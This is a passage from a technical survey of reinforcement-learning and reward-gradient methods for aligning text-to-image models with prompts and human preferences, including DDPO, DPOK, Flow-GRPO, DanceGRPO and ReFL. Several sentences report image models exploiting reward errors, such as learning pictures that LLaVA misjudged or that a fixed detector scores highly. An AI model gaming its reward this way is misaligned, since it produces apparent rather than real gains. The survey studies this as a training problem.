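All four datasets record a single overall preference, which is their main weakness for prompt following. Xu and colleagues told their annotators to put fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the prompt "for most tasks". Annotators were to prefer the picture that matched the prompt better only if its match was clearly better and it was only slightly worse in the other respects. Wu and colleagues asked their raters to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal" as well as the prompt.

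Suppose the raters' choices imply that a missing dog lowers a picture's score by 0.5 points and dull lighting lowers it by 0.8. A beautifully lit picture of one dog then scores 0.3 points more than a dull picture of two, and the reward model predicts that 57% of people will prefer it. An image model trained on this reward gains more from better lighting than from a second dog, and lighting may well be easier to learn.

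The aesthetic predictor gives some idea of how much looks matter in the data. It doesn't use the prompt, yet it agrees with the raters of Wu and colleagues 76.8% of the time, almost as often as another person does and far more often than CLIP. This is surely partly because the comparison includes weak models, whose pictures are both ugly and a poor match for the prompt. Still, a reward model could do well on this test while making little use of the prompt.

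On Pick-a-Pic, the same aesthetic predictor does no better than chance, so users were choosing by something other than general visual appeal. Even so, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours prettier pictures than CLIP does, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". When they used PickScore to select one picture out of 100, its choice had a higher aesthetic score than CLIP's in 68.5% of cases, and a higher CLIP score than the aesthetic predictor's in 90.5%. PickScore evidently responds to both content and looks, but nobody can tell from the score alone which of them raised a given picture's score.

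### Asking for more than a preference

One remedy is to collect separate ratings and train a separate reward on each. Xu and colleagues had the ratings for this, but they trained ImageReward on the overall rankings. Separate ratings may also not be independent of each other. Average ratings for match, fidelity and overall quality rose and fell together across their categories of prompt. Match ratings also tended to be higher when phrases like "8k" and "highly detailed", which hardly change what the picture should contain, made up a larger share of the prompt. These prompts may have produced better matches, or raters may be more generous about content when a picture looks good. Xu and colleagues suspect that very poor quality affects judgments of whether an object matches the text.

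In RichHF-18K, a dataset from 2024, raters mark where a picture goes wrong. According to Liang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback*, the dataset records the regions with visual defects, the regions that don't match the prompt, the prompt words that the picture gets wrong, and four separate scores. A network then learns to predict all of these. If the prompt specifies two green dogs and the picture shows only one, a rater can mark the word "two". That mark is much harder to mistake for a complaint about the lighting than a low score would be. However, marking takes longer than choosing between two pictures, and the marks must still be converted into a number for training.

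Question-answering checks give a similar level of detail without raters. A language model splits the prompt into questions, and a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, answers them for each picture. "Two green dogs in a city" becomes four questions: whether there are dogs, whether there are exactly two, whether they are green, and whether the setting is a city. A picture of one green dog in a city passes three of the four. If the reward is the share of questions passed, this picture gets 0.75, and adding a second green dog would raise it to 1. An all-or-nothing reward would give the picture zero. This is stricter, but the image model almost never gets long prompts entirely right, so nearly all its pictures for them would score zero and training would have little to learn from. Both kinds of reward depend on how accurately the vision-language model answers the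 questions, and some of these models also have trouble counting.

### Reward models built on vision-language models

Vision-language models can also replace CLIP as the basis of a preference score. Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it on a new dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. The pictures include high-quality photographs and the output of 16 image models. Most pairs had 9 to 19 raters each, and another group came from the choices of Midjourney users.

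HPSv3 outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each picture instead of a single score, and the predicted preference is an average over the possible scores. If two pictures have means of 1.2 and 0.4 and no spread, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 0.69. If each score has a spread of 1, it drops to about 0.64. The model can therefore make a less confident prediction for a close pair, which reduces the training loss when the label is unexpected.

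On pairs from the new dataset, HPSv3 matched people's choices 76.9% of the time. PickScore reached 65.6%, Human Preference Score v2 65.3% and ImageReward 58.6%, while CLIP, at 48.6%, was slightly below chance. The older reward models were trained mainly on pictures from Stable Diffusion and its contemporaries, and they seem to have become less accurate as image models improved. HPSv3 also had the advantage of being the only one trained on this kind of data. Ma and colleagues trained it only on pairs for which their confidence in the raters' verdict was above 95%, which removes mistakes but also close calls on which people legitimately disagree.

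Most of the improvement came from the larger network. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on the same data, it reached 63.5%, and the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%. The seven-billion-parameter version reached 76.3% with the ordinary loss, and including the spread added only 0.6 points.

HPSv3 combines content and looks in one score, though, because its raters also gave a single overall verdict based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and coherence. In Ma and colleagues' HPSv3 ranking of image models, Stable Diffusion XL scores 8.20 and Stable Diffusion 3 only 5.31, yet Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is well ahead of Stable Diffusion XL on GenEval. The two tests use different prompts, and GenEval's are very plain, but such a large disagreement is a good reason not to treat a high HPSv3 score as evidence of prompt following.

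### Detectors and text readers as rewards

A reward can measure whether a picture follows the prompt instead of predicting human preferences. GenEval's object detector can check whether a picture contains two dogs and whether they are green, and researchers can run the same check during training and give a picture one point if it passes. For lettering, a text-recognition program can extract the words from the picture and compare them with the words in the prompt. If the word on a sign should be OPEN and the program extracts OPFN, one letter in four is wrong, and a simple reward would be 0.75.

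These rewards suit prompt following well because better lighting doesn't raise the score. They also take little enough compute to run on millions of pictures. But they cover only what a program can detect, and an object detector can't judge whether a street looks melancholy. Detectors also make mistakes, as Kamath and colleagues found with GenEval's. Because the reward doesn't measure looks, training needs some other restraint, such as a KL penalty or a second reward for looks. The image model can also learn to exploit errors in any fixed reward, including one learned from people.

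The detector's reward doesn't include anyone's opinion of a generated picture, so training on it isn't RLHF, even in the loose sense. Human input was limited to labelling the photographs the detector learned from and choosing which properties to check. Training on question-answering checks isn't RLHF either, although the vision-language model that answers the questions may have learned from human feedback.

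This may not lose much for counts, colours and spelling. People should agree on whether a picture shows two dogs, and the main reason to ask them is that programs sometimes get it wrong. The loss matters more for how good a picture looks, because people disagree about that even when they judge carefully.

### When users want different things

A single reward model has to average over its raters. Suppose one picture is one unit more colourful than another. One user's reward rises by a point per unit of colour, while another's falls by a point. The first user will prefer the more colourful picture 73% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A shared reward fitted to both would give colour no weight and predict an even split, which is wrong for both users.

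Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fit a separate reward for each user. They started with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods, and had a vision-language model record which of them appear in each of 50,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic. An autoencoder compressed the attributes to 50 dimensions. A shared network $s(c,x)$ then learned to score any picture on these dimensions, and the reward for user $u$ is a weighted sum of the scores,

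$$r_u(c,x)=\lambda_u^{\top}s(c,x),\qquad \lambda_u=G+b_u .$$

Here $G$ holds the weights that all users share, and $b_u$ holds one user's deviations from them. Training fits both to the users' past choices by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty on large deviations. The reward model for a user who has made only a few choices therefore stays close to the average, and the deviations can grow as the user makes more choices.

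Bai and colleagues tested personal weights on 631 Pick-a-Pic users, holding out 50 choices from each. The personal weights predicted about 77% of these choices, compared with about 70% for weights shared by everyone. The gain may be somewhat inflated because the Pick-a-Pic app keeps the winning picture on the screen for the next comparison, so the same picture can appear in both a user's training pairs and test pairs. All 631 users had also recorded more than 60 choices, and most people who try an image model will record far fewer.

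The evidence that personal rewards lead to better pictures is weaker. Bai and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusted the starting noise of each picture to raise the user's personal reward. These pictures beat the model's ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons, but GPT-5.5 judged them using a profile of each user's past choices, and the users never saw them.

The attributes mostly describe style, so a personal reward of this kind mainly captures taste. A reward for prompt following could stay the same for everyone, because whether a picture contains two dogs doesn't depend on who is looking. Taste and prompt following seem to have been fairly independent in this experiment, since the average CLIP match with the prompt was 0.281 with personal rewards and 0.283 without them.

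## Reinforcement learning on the denoising steps

RLHF needs the probability of each whole output. A diffusion model can't readily supply this for a finished picture $x_0$, because many different chains of latents can end in the same picture and its probability is an integral over all of them:

$$p_\theta(x_0\mid c)=\int p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)\,dx_{1:T}.$$

In May 2023, *DPOK* and a paper by Black and colleagues proposed the same way around this obstacle. Black and colleagues named their method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Both papers drew on a method that Ying Fan and Kangwook Lee had published a few months earlier to generate realistic pictures in fewer denoising steps. They use the probability of the particular chain of latents that led to a picture instead of the probability of the picture itself.

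### A picture as a series of actions

Each denoising step samples from a normal distribution whose mean and spread are known, so the probability density of the sample can be calculated exactly. This makes denoising a Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning, in which a program repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and may receive a reward. Text generation with a language model fits this setting in much the same way.

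| Term | Language model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current latent $x_t$ |
| Action | The next token | The slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-1}$ |
| Policy | The probabilities of possible next tokens | The normal distribution $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ |
| Reward | The score of the finished response | $r(x_0,c)$ after the last step, zero before it |

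For a single step,

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant},$$

and the log-probability of the whole chain is the sum over its steps, plus a term for the starting noise, which training can't change. The aim is to raise the average reward $J(\theta)=\mathbb E[r(x_0,c)]$. Because $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient of this average is itself an average over sampled chains:

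$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right].$$

This policy gradient uses only the reward's value, so the reward doesn't have to be differentiable with respect to the pixels. It can come from a preference model, an object detector or the image's file size.

Suppose the network's mean for one number in the latent is 0.50, and the sampler's randomness turns this into 0.60. With this formula, training moves the mean slightly towards 0.60 if the finished picture scores well, and away from it if the picture scores badly. Most of these random deviations do not affect whether the second dog appears. Only averaging over many pictures separates the ones that do from the rest, so the method needs many samples.

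The raw reward makes this average noisier than necessary. If every picture scores between 5 and 6, every update reinforces whatever the model did, even though only the small differences between scores are informative. Black and colleagues therefore keep a running mean and standard deviation of the reward for each prompt, then subtract the mean from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. The result is an advantage $A$, which is positive for pictures that score above the prompt's average and negative for those that score below it.

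### The ratio and the clipping

Generating pictures is expensive, since each one takes 50 denoising steps in DDPO. Yet the policy gradient is valid only for pictures from the current model, and a single update makes the whole batch slightly out of date. To get several updates out of one batch, Black and colleagues weight each step by the ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

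where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the weights that generated the batch. In the example above, let the spread be 0.1. If an update moves the mean from 0.50 to 0.51, the draw of 0.60 becomes about 10% more probable, and $\rho_t=1.10$.

The weighting becomes unreliable when the two models drift far apart. DDPO borrows the remedy from PPO and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

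where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. For a good picture, the expression stops growing once $\rho_t$ passes $1+\varepsilon$, so training gains nothing by making that step still more probable. For a bad picture it stops once $\rho_t$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. If a ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum leaves the correction in force. Black and colleagues found that they needed a very small limit, $\varepsilon=0.0001$, so real updates are far gentler than the one in the example. Each round consisted of 256 new pictures and four updates.

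When the researchers trained only the prediction that uses the prompt and then sampled with classifier-free guidance as usual, performance fell quickly after the first round. They suspect that each update left the guidance scale badly matched to the new network. They solved the problem by training on the guided prediction, the combination that the sampler uses.

### DDPO and its LLaVA reward

Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four rewards. One favoured pictures that compress to a small file, another favoured pictures that compress poorly, and a third was the aesthetic predictor. On each of these three, DDPO reached a higher reward than reward-weighted regression, a repeated version of Lee and colleagues' method, for the same number of scored pictures.

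Reward-weighted regression had a theoretical disadvantage because its denoising loss only approximates the log-probability of a picture. It also trained on older data, since it generated 10,000 pictures per round while DDPO generated 256. To test whether the older data explained why it did worse than DDPO, the researchers varied how often it collected new pictures. Collecting them more often helped up to a point and then hurt, and reward-weighted regression did not match DDPO at any setting.

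The fourth reward, for prompt following, was missing from that comparison. The vision-language model LLaVA was given the generated picture and a question such as "what is happening in this image?", and it wrote a short description. BERTScore, a text-comparison measure, then scored the description against the prompt. The researchers used its recall version, which measures how well the description covers the words of the prompt. If the prompt is "a monkey washing dishes" and the description mentions only a monkey, the score falls, while extra details about the kitchen barely lower it. The reward can't take account of anything in the picture that LLaVA's description leaves out.

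The prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. During training, the sample pictures came to match the prompts much better, though they also became more cartoon-like. The average score rose for all three activities. The rise looks modest, but Black and colleagues point out that small changes in BERTScore can correspond to large differences in meaning. They didn't have people count how many pictures were right before and after training, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. In a separate trial with counting prompts, the model learned to produce pictures that LLaVA misjudged.

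The original model never succeeded with some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues think that training on this prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing. The model improved on it because it could learn from prompts about other animals riding bikes. Zhang and Liu later found the same kind of transfer for spatial relations.

The training also carried over to new prompts. The fine-tuned model drew capybaras washing dishes and ducks taking exams, although neither capybaras nor exams had appeared in training. The evidence for prompt following consists of sample pictures, and the researchers measured generalization only for the aesthetic reward. That improvement carried over very well to 38 new animals and less well to 50 everyday objects.

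### DPOK and the KL penalty

DDPO had no KL penalty. Black and colleagues instead stopped each run before the pictures began to deteriorate. *DPOK* makes the penalty a central part of its method.

Ideally the penalty would compare the finished pictures of the trained and original models, but that again requires probabilities nobody can compute. *DPOK* proves that the divergence between finished pictures is never larger than the sum of the divergences at the individual steps, and penalises the sum instead. With the same spread in both models, the divergence at one step is

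$$\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

Moving one mean from 0.50 to 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the KL divergence summed over the denoising steps. This sum can overstate the drift, since two models may produce much the same pictures through different intermediate steps.

The reward was ImageReward, and the main experiment used four prompts.

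| Skill | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Colour | A green colored rabbit |
| Composition | A cat and a dog |
| Count | Four wolves in the park |
| Location | A dog on the moon |

*DPOK* used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of four prompts, training each copy on 20,000 pictures it had generated. For comparison, *DPOK* trained other copies on a fixed set of 20,000 pictures weighted by reward, with their own KL penalty. The reinforcement learning copies had higher ImageReward scores on all four prompts. Eight raters compared groups of four pictures from the two kinds of model and preferred those from reinforcement learning for both prompt following and image quality. The fine-tuned models added wolves that the original model had left out, and drew a dog on the moon where the original had drawn an astronaut.

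A model trained on a single prompt is of little use by itself, so *DPOK* also trained on larger sets of prompts. Training on 104 COCO captions at once raised the average ImageReward from 0.22 to 0.55, and training on 183 prompts from DrawBench, a test set from Google's Imagen project, raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. The aesthetic scores barely changed. The ImageReward scores are weak evidence of prompt following because they were measured on the training prompts with the same reward model used in training. When *DPOK* checked ImageReward against yes-or-no human labels, ImageReward scored the better picture higher 86% of the time for colour, 74% for counting, and 80% for location, where it was no better than plain CLIP.

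A reward trained on human judgments can also correct how a model interprets an ambiguous prompt. Given the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a brand of bourbon and the web has many pictures of it. Training raised the ImageReward score on this prompt from −0.52 to 1.12, and the model drew flowers.

*DPOK* tested the KL penalty only on the green rabbit prompt. Training with the penalty gave both a high reward and a high aesthetic score, whereas training without it could produce garish colours and unnatural shapes. Black and colleagues later trained a single model on all four *DPOK* prompts without a penalty and reported higher rewards than *DPOK* on each. Their learning rate and other settings also differed, so this doesn't show that the penalty lowered *DPOK*'s rewards. On the wolves prompt, their aesthetic score had begun to drop within 25,000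 pictures.

### Adding noise to a flow-matching model

The method didn't fit flow-matching models, because their usual sampler adds no randomness after the seed. Each step then has only one possible action, and the ratio $\rho_t$ has no usable value. The policy gradient needs variation within the denoising steps, so varying the seed is not enough, even though it produces different pictures.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, replaced this sampler during training with a noisy one. Let $t$ run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the picture), let $h$ be the size of a step, and let $\hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$ be the noise that the network's velocity implies. One step is then

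$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta-\frac{h\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon+\sigma_t\sqrt h\;\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh random noise. The first two terms are the ordinary deterministic step. The third removes some extra noise, and the last puts the same amount back in a new random form.

The noise removed and the noise added have to balance, or the latent would be noisier or cleaner than those the network was trained on at that point. With $t=0.5$, $\sigma_t=0.7$ and $h=0.1$, and ignoring the ordinary step, the third term lowers the standard deviation of the latent's noise from 0.5 to 0.451. The fresh noise has a variance of $0.7^2\times0.1=0.049$, which brings the standard deviation back to $\sqrt{0.451^2+0.049}\approx0.502$. The small error disappears as the steps get shorter. Liu and colleagues use the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under drift and noise, to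 prove that the noisy sampler produces the same distribution of latents as the deterministic one at every $t$. With 40 steps, they couldn't see a difference between the two samplers' pictures.

Each step is now a normal distribution again, with spread $\sigma_t\sqrt h$, so the ratio and the KL penalty can be computed as before. The researchers set $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ and tried several noise levels $a$. At 0.1, the pictures varied too little and learning was slow. Learning was fastest at 0.7, and raising $a$ to 1.0 brought no further improvement. Much higher levels spoiled the pictures so badly that the reward was zero and training failed.

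They also found that they could speed up training by using lower-quality pictures, since the method only compares the pictures with one another. Cutting the sampler from 40 steps to 10 blurred details and shifted colours, but training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward. Cutting to 5 steps didn't reliably help. After training, the model goes back to 40 steps.

### Advantages within a group

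The other half of Flow-GRPO is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which came from the training of language models on mathematics. PPO usually trains an extra network to predict the reward to expect from each state. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ pictures, and picture $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

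Every step of that picture shares the same advantage. Training then maximises

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_t^i\Big],$$

averaged over prompts. Apart from the group, this is DDPO's clipped objective with a KL penalty like *DPOK*'s. DDPO already compared each picture with a running average for its prompt, but a running average is only useful if prompts recur often. A group supplies its own average on the spot, so each prompt can be new.

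Suppose the prompt is "two green dogs in a city", and two of eight pictures are right. With a reward of 1 for a correct picture and 0 for any other, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. The correct pictures get

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73,$$

and the six others get $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The update makes the steps that led to the two correct pictures more probable and the steps behind the other six less probable. Had only one picture been right, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

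If all eight pictures are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes only the KL penalty. For a prompt that succeeds 4% of the time, this happens in 72% of groups of eight. Liu and colleagues used groups of 24, which lowers the figure to 38%, but no group size helps with a prompt that never succeeds.

A graded reward avoids some of these empty groups. For counting, Flow-GRPO uses the reward $1-|N-N^*|/N^*$, where $N$ is the number of objects found and $N^*$ the number requested. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a picture with three gets 0.75 and one with two gets 0.5, so a group can move the model toward the right count even when none of its pictures has four.

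A preference score rarely gives two pictures exactly the same reward, but that doesn't solve the problem. If eight pictures all lack the second dog and their scores differ slightly because of the lighting, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences to the size of the advantages in the example above. The model then learns about lighting but nothing about the missing dog.

### From 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval

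Liu and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 24 A800 processors, with a different reward for each of three tasks.

| Reward | Measured on test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector, with GenEval's rules | GenEval score | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Text-recognition program | Text accuracy | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| PickScore | Average PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

For the first task, they generated training prompts from GenEval's templates and removed any that appeared in the test set, even with the two objects swapped. They included more prompts for skills the original model was weak at, such as position and counting, and none for single objects. The trained model scored 0.95, above the 0.84 they list for GPT-4o, and improved most in position.

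The improvement is too large to be sampling noise, but it was measured on a narrow kind of prompt. The training and test prompts share the same templates, and the same detector supplied the reward and scored the final pictures, so the model could easily have learned to produce images that this detector scores highly. As far as anyone has reported, GPT-4o and the other models in the comparison were not trained on GenEval's rules, so the ranking is less informative than the gain over the original model.

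The text prompts all described a sign with some words on it. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 of them for training and 1,000 for testing. The reward is roughly the share of characters that need no correction, so an accuracy of 0.92 means that about 8% of characters needed correction on average. This average doesn't show how many signs were perfect. The task shows that a reward can improve lettering the model could already partly produce.

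Liu and colleagues also tested whether the update rule mattered or whether any training on fresh, scored pictures would work as well. They compared Flow-GRPO with other methods using groups of the same size, including one that fine-tuned the model on the best picture in each group and one that weighted the pictures by reward. Flow-GRPO beat both by a wide margin, and the reward-weighted method did not improve with time, as Black and colleagues had found on an older model. The KL penalty slowed training but kept the pictures from deteriorating, and it did not lower the final GenEval score.

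### DanceGRPO and the choice of reward

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced nearly the same idea in the same month. It works on both diffusion and flow-matching models, and on video as well as images. All the pictures in a group start from the same seed, so they differ only through the noise added during denoising. The method updates the model on a random selection of steps to save computation, and it omits the KL penalty by default because the penalty made little difference in tests.

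DanceGRPO argues that DDPO and DPOK become unstable beyond about 100 prompts, whereas its own training always used more than 10,000. The limit can't be that strict, since DDPO used 398 animals as prompts for its file-size rewards and DPOK used 183 prompts, but neither came near 10,000. In a direct comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a later version of Human Preference Score v2 as the reward, DanceGRPO raised the score from 0.239 to 0.365, while DDPO raised it to 0.297.

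Their GenEval results matter more for prompt following, because GenEval's detector played no part in this training.

| GenEval score | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.421 | 0.659 |
| Trained on the preference score | 0.521 | 0.561 |
| Trained on the preference score and CLIP | 0.522 | 0.687 |

Training on human preferences alone improved Stable Diffusion 1.4 but made FLUX, the newer model, almost ten points worse, even as FLUX's preference score rose from 0.304 to 0.372. Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets so much wrong that a picture people like better is often also more complete. FLUX already draws most simple requests correctly, so the easiest way to raise the reward was probably to change how the pictures look. Adding CLIP's matching score as a second reward turned FLUX's decline into a small gain, even though CLIP measures content only crudely. Xue and colleagues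 compute the advantages for each reward separately and then add them, so that a reward with large numbers doesn't dominate the other.

Training a flow-matching image model this way took 32 H800 processors, compared with 8 for Stable Diffusion.

### Cheaper training on fewer steps

Much of the later work tries to reduce this computation. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) adds noise only inside a short window of steps and uses the deterministic sampler for the rest, so only the steps in the window need ratios and updates. The window starts at the noisiest steps, where the layout of the picture takes shape, and moves during training towards the last steps, which fill in the details.

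MixGRPO cut training time by nearly half compared with DanceGRPO. A faster variant, which takes larger steps once the window has passed, cut it by 71%. On FLUX, MixGRPO raised the average ImageReward from 1.088 to 1.629, while DanceGRPO reached 1.436. In the *MixGRPO* tests, DanceGRPO's results got much worse when it trained on too few randomly chosen steps, which qualifies the claim in *DanceGRPO* that training could skip many steps without loss. The choice of steps seems to matter, since even a window that stayed on the early steps did well. That fits the problem of the missing dog, because a late step can sharpen a dog but hardly add one. ImageReward measures both content and looks, so these gains don't show how much prompt following improved.

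Giving every step the same advantage is also wasteful. If the early steps got the layout right but the last steps ruined the dog's face, training punishes the early steps too. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this as a severe problem for visual tasks. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) is one attempt to divide the credit among the steps. The core of the method has changed less, and *AdaGRPO* (2026) still builds on the same clipped objective with group-relative advantages.

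### Doing without the noisy sampler

Other researchers have questioned whether the added noise is necessary. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) keeps the deterministic sampler and replaces the step probabilities with a comparison based on distances between latents.

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) departs further from DDPO. It generates pictures with any sampler, scores them, and then adds noise to the finished pictures as ordinary training does. It needs no step probabilities at all. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out the formulas. With $v_{\text{old}}$ for the velocity predicted by the model that generated the pictures, the method defines

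$$v^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta .$$

(The $\beta$ here sets the strength of the update and has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) For a picture with reward $r$ between 0 and 1 and true velocity $v$, the loss is

$$r\,\lVert v^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v^--v\rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the old model predicts 0.5 for one number in the velocity towards a generated picture, the true value is 0.7, and $\beta=1$. If the picture is good ($r=1$), the loss is smallest when the new model predicts 0.7, so the model learns to imitate the picture. If the picture is bad ($r=0$), the loss is smallest at 0.3, equally far on the other side of 0.5, so the model moves away from the picture. At $r=0.5$ the prediction stays at 0.5. Reward-weighted training lacks this push away from bad pictures, which may be part of the reason it repeatedly performed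 worse than policy gradients.

*DiffusionNFT* reports being up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, a best-case figure from the method's own developers. The trained model also did better without classifier-free guidance than comparison models with it, which would remove the need for one of the two predictions at every sampling step. *MeanFlowNFT* extends the method to models that learn an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path and can therefore generate an image in very few steps.

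## Training through the reward's gradient or directly on preference pairs

Policy gradient methods use only a reward model's score, so they need many images to learn what makes one good. But most reward models are neural networks, so a program can also calculate how a small change to any part of an image would change the score. Several methods use this information, the reward's gradient, to train the image model. Others train directly on preference pairs, without a reward model.

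### ReFL and the last ten steps

For a picture $x_0$ made by a model with weights $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta r(x_0,c)=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor is the effect of each number in the picture on the score, and the second is the effect of each weight on the picture. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, computes both by working backwards from the score. Suppose raising one number in the latent by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.003. A policy gradient has to estimate this effect from many random deviations, while backpropagation computes it from a single picture, along with the effect of every other number in the latent.

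Memory is the obstacle to training through the reward's gradient. The denoising network runs 40 or 50 times per picture, and backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every run it passes through. Xu and colleagues introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) together with ImageReward. ReFL avoids most of this memory use by stopping the sampler early and going straight to the network's current estimate of the clean picture.

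To see when these guesses are good enough to score, Xu and colleagues followed one landscape prompt through 40 denoising steps with different seeds. Up to step 15, when the guesses are still blurred averages, ImageReward scored them all low. The better pictures began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores didn't generally separate good pictures from bad ones until after about step 30.

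One round of ReFL therefore goes like this:

1. The program trains the model briefly on captioned web pictures with the ordinary denoising loss, which limits overfitting to the reward.
2. It takes a user's prompt, draws a seed and picks one of the last ten steps at random.
3. It denoises up to that step without keeping anything for backpropagation.
4. It runs the chosen step with backpropagation switched on, jumps to the clean latent and decodes it into a picture.
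5. The reward model scores the picture, and the gradient of the score passes back through the decoder and that single step to update the weights.

Xu and colleagues chose the step at random because training only through the last step was very unstable and gave bad results.

They tested ReFL on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against three methods that use the reward model's scores but not its gradient. Dataset filtering trains on selected pictures and labels the bad ones as "weird". RAFT repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its own best-scoring pictures. The third was Lee and colleagues' reward-weighted training. The table shows how often people preferred each model's pictures to the original model's.

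| Method | 466 user prompts | 90 difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5% | 43.3% |

ReFL's advantage is modest. The raters ranked pictures by overall preference, so the table doesn't show how much of that advantage came from better prompt following. RAFT got worse with repetition and won only 21.0% of comparisons on user prompts after its third round.

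### DRaFT and AlignProp reach further back

Two papers from autumn 2023 showed that the gradient can pass through the whole denoising process. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp. Both methods start from pure noise, run the sampler to the end and score the finished picture.

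Prabhudesai and colleagues calculate that training Stable Diffusion on one picture at a time takes about 20 gigabytes of memory, so backpropagating through 50 chained steps would need about a terabyte. Both methods reduce this in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, about 800,000 numbers instead of 800 million, which halves the memory to about 500 gigabytes. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the rest when backpropagation reaches them. This brings the total down to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor, but roughly doubles the computation per update.

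Even with the memory problem solved, passing the gradient through more steps causes trouble because each step can enlarge it. If every step enlarged it by 10%, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as the number of steps grows, and that limiting their size helped only partly. DRaFT worked best when the gradient passed through only the last step, and performance declined beyond ten steps.

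Training through the last step can change what a picture contains, even though the layout is settled long before. The same weights run at every step, so a change learned at the end also affects the beginning. Clark and colleagues checked this by switching on the trained LoRA weights for only part of the sampling process, and found that the early steps mattered as well as the late ones.

DRaFT-LV gets more training signal from each picture by adding a little fresh noise to the finished picture, removing it with one denoising step and scoring the result. Doing this twice per picture made training about twice as efficient for about 10% more computation. With the aesthetic predictor as the reward, DRaFT learned more than 200 times as fast as DDPO.

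AlignProp gave the opposite result on path length. After 100 epochs, the average reward from Human Preference Score v2 was 2.91 when the gradient passed through one step, 3.14 when it passed through ten, and 3.30 when the number of steps was drawn at random between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues used random lengths because passing the gradient through all 50 steps every time made the model produce the same picture for every prompt within two training epochs. Random lengths may avoid some of the damage that a fixed long path does, but the two papers also used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different training settings, so the best length remains unclear. The success of DRaFT's last-step version also conflicts with the instability that Xu and colleagues reported, perhaps because DRaFT trained only LoRA weights.

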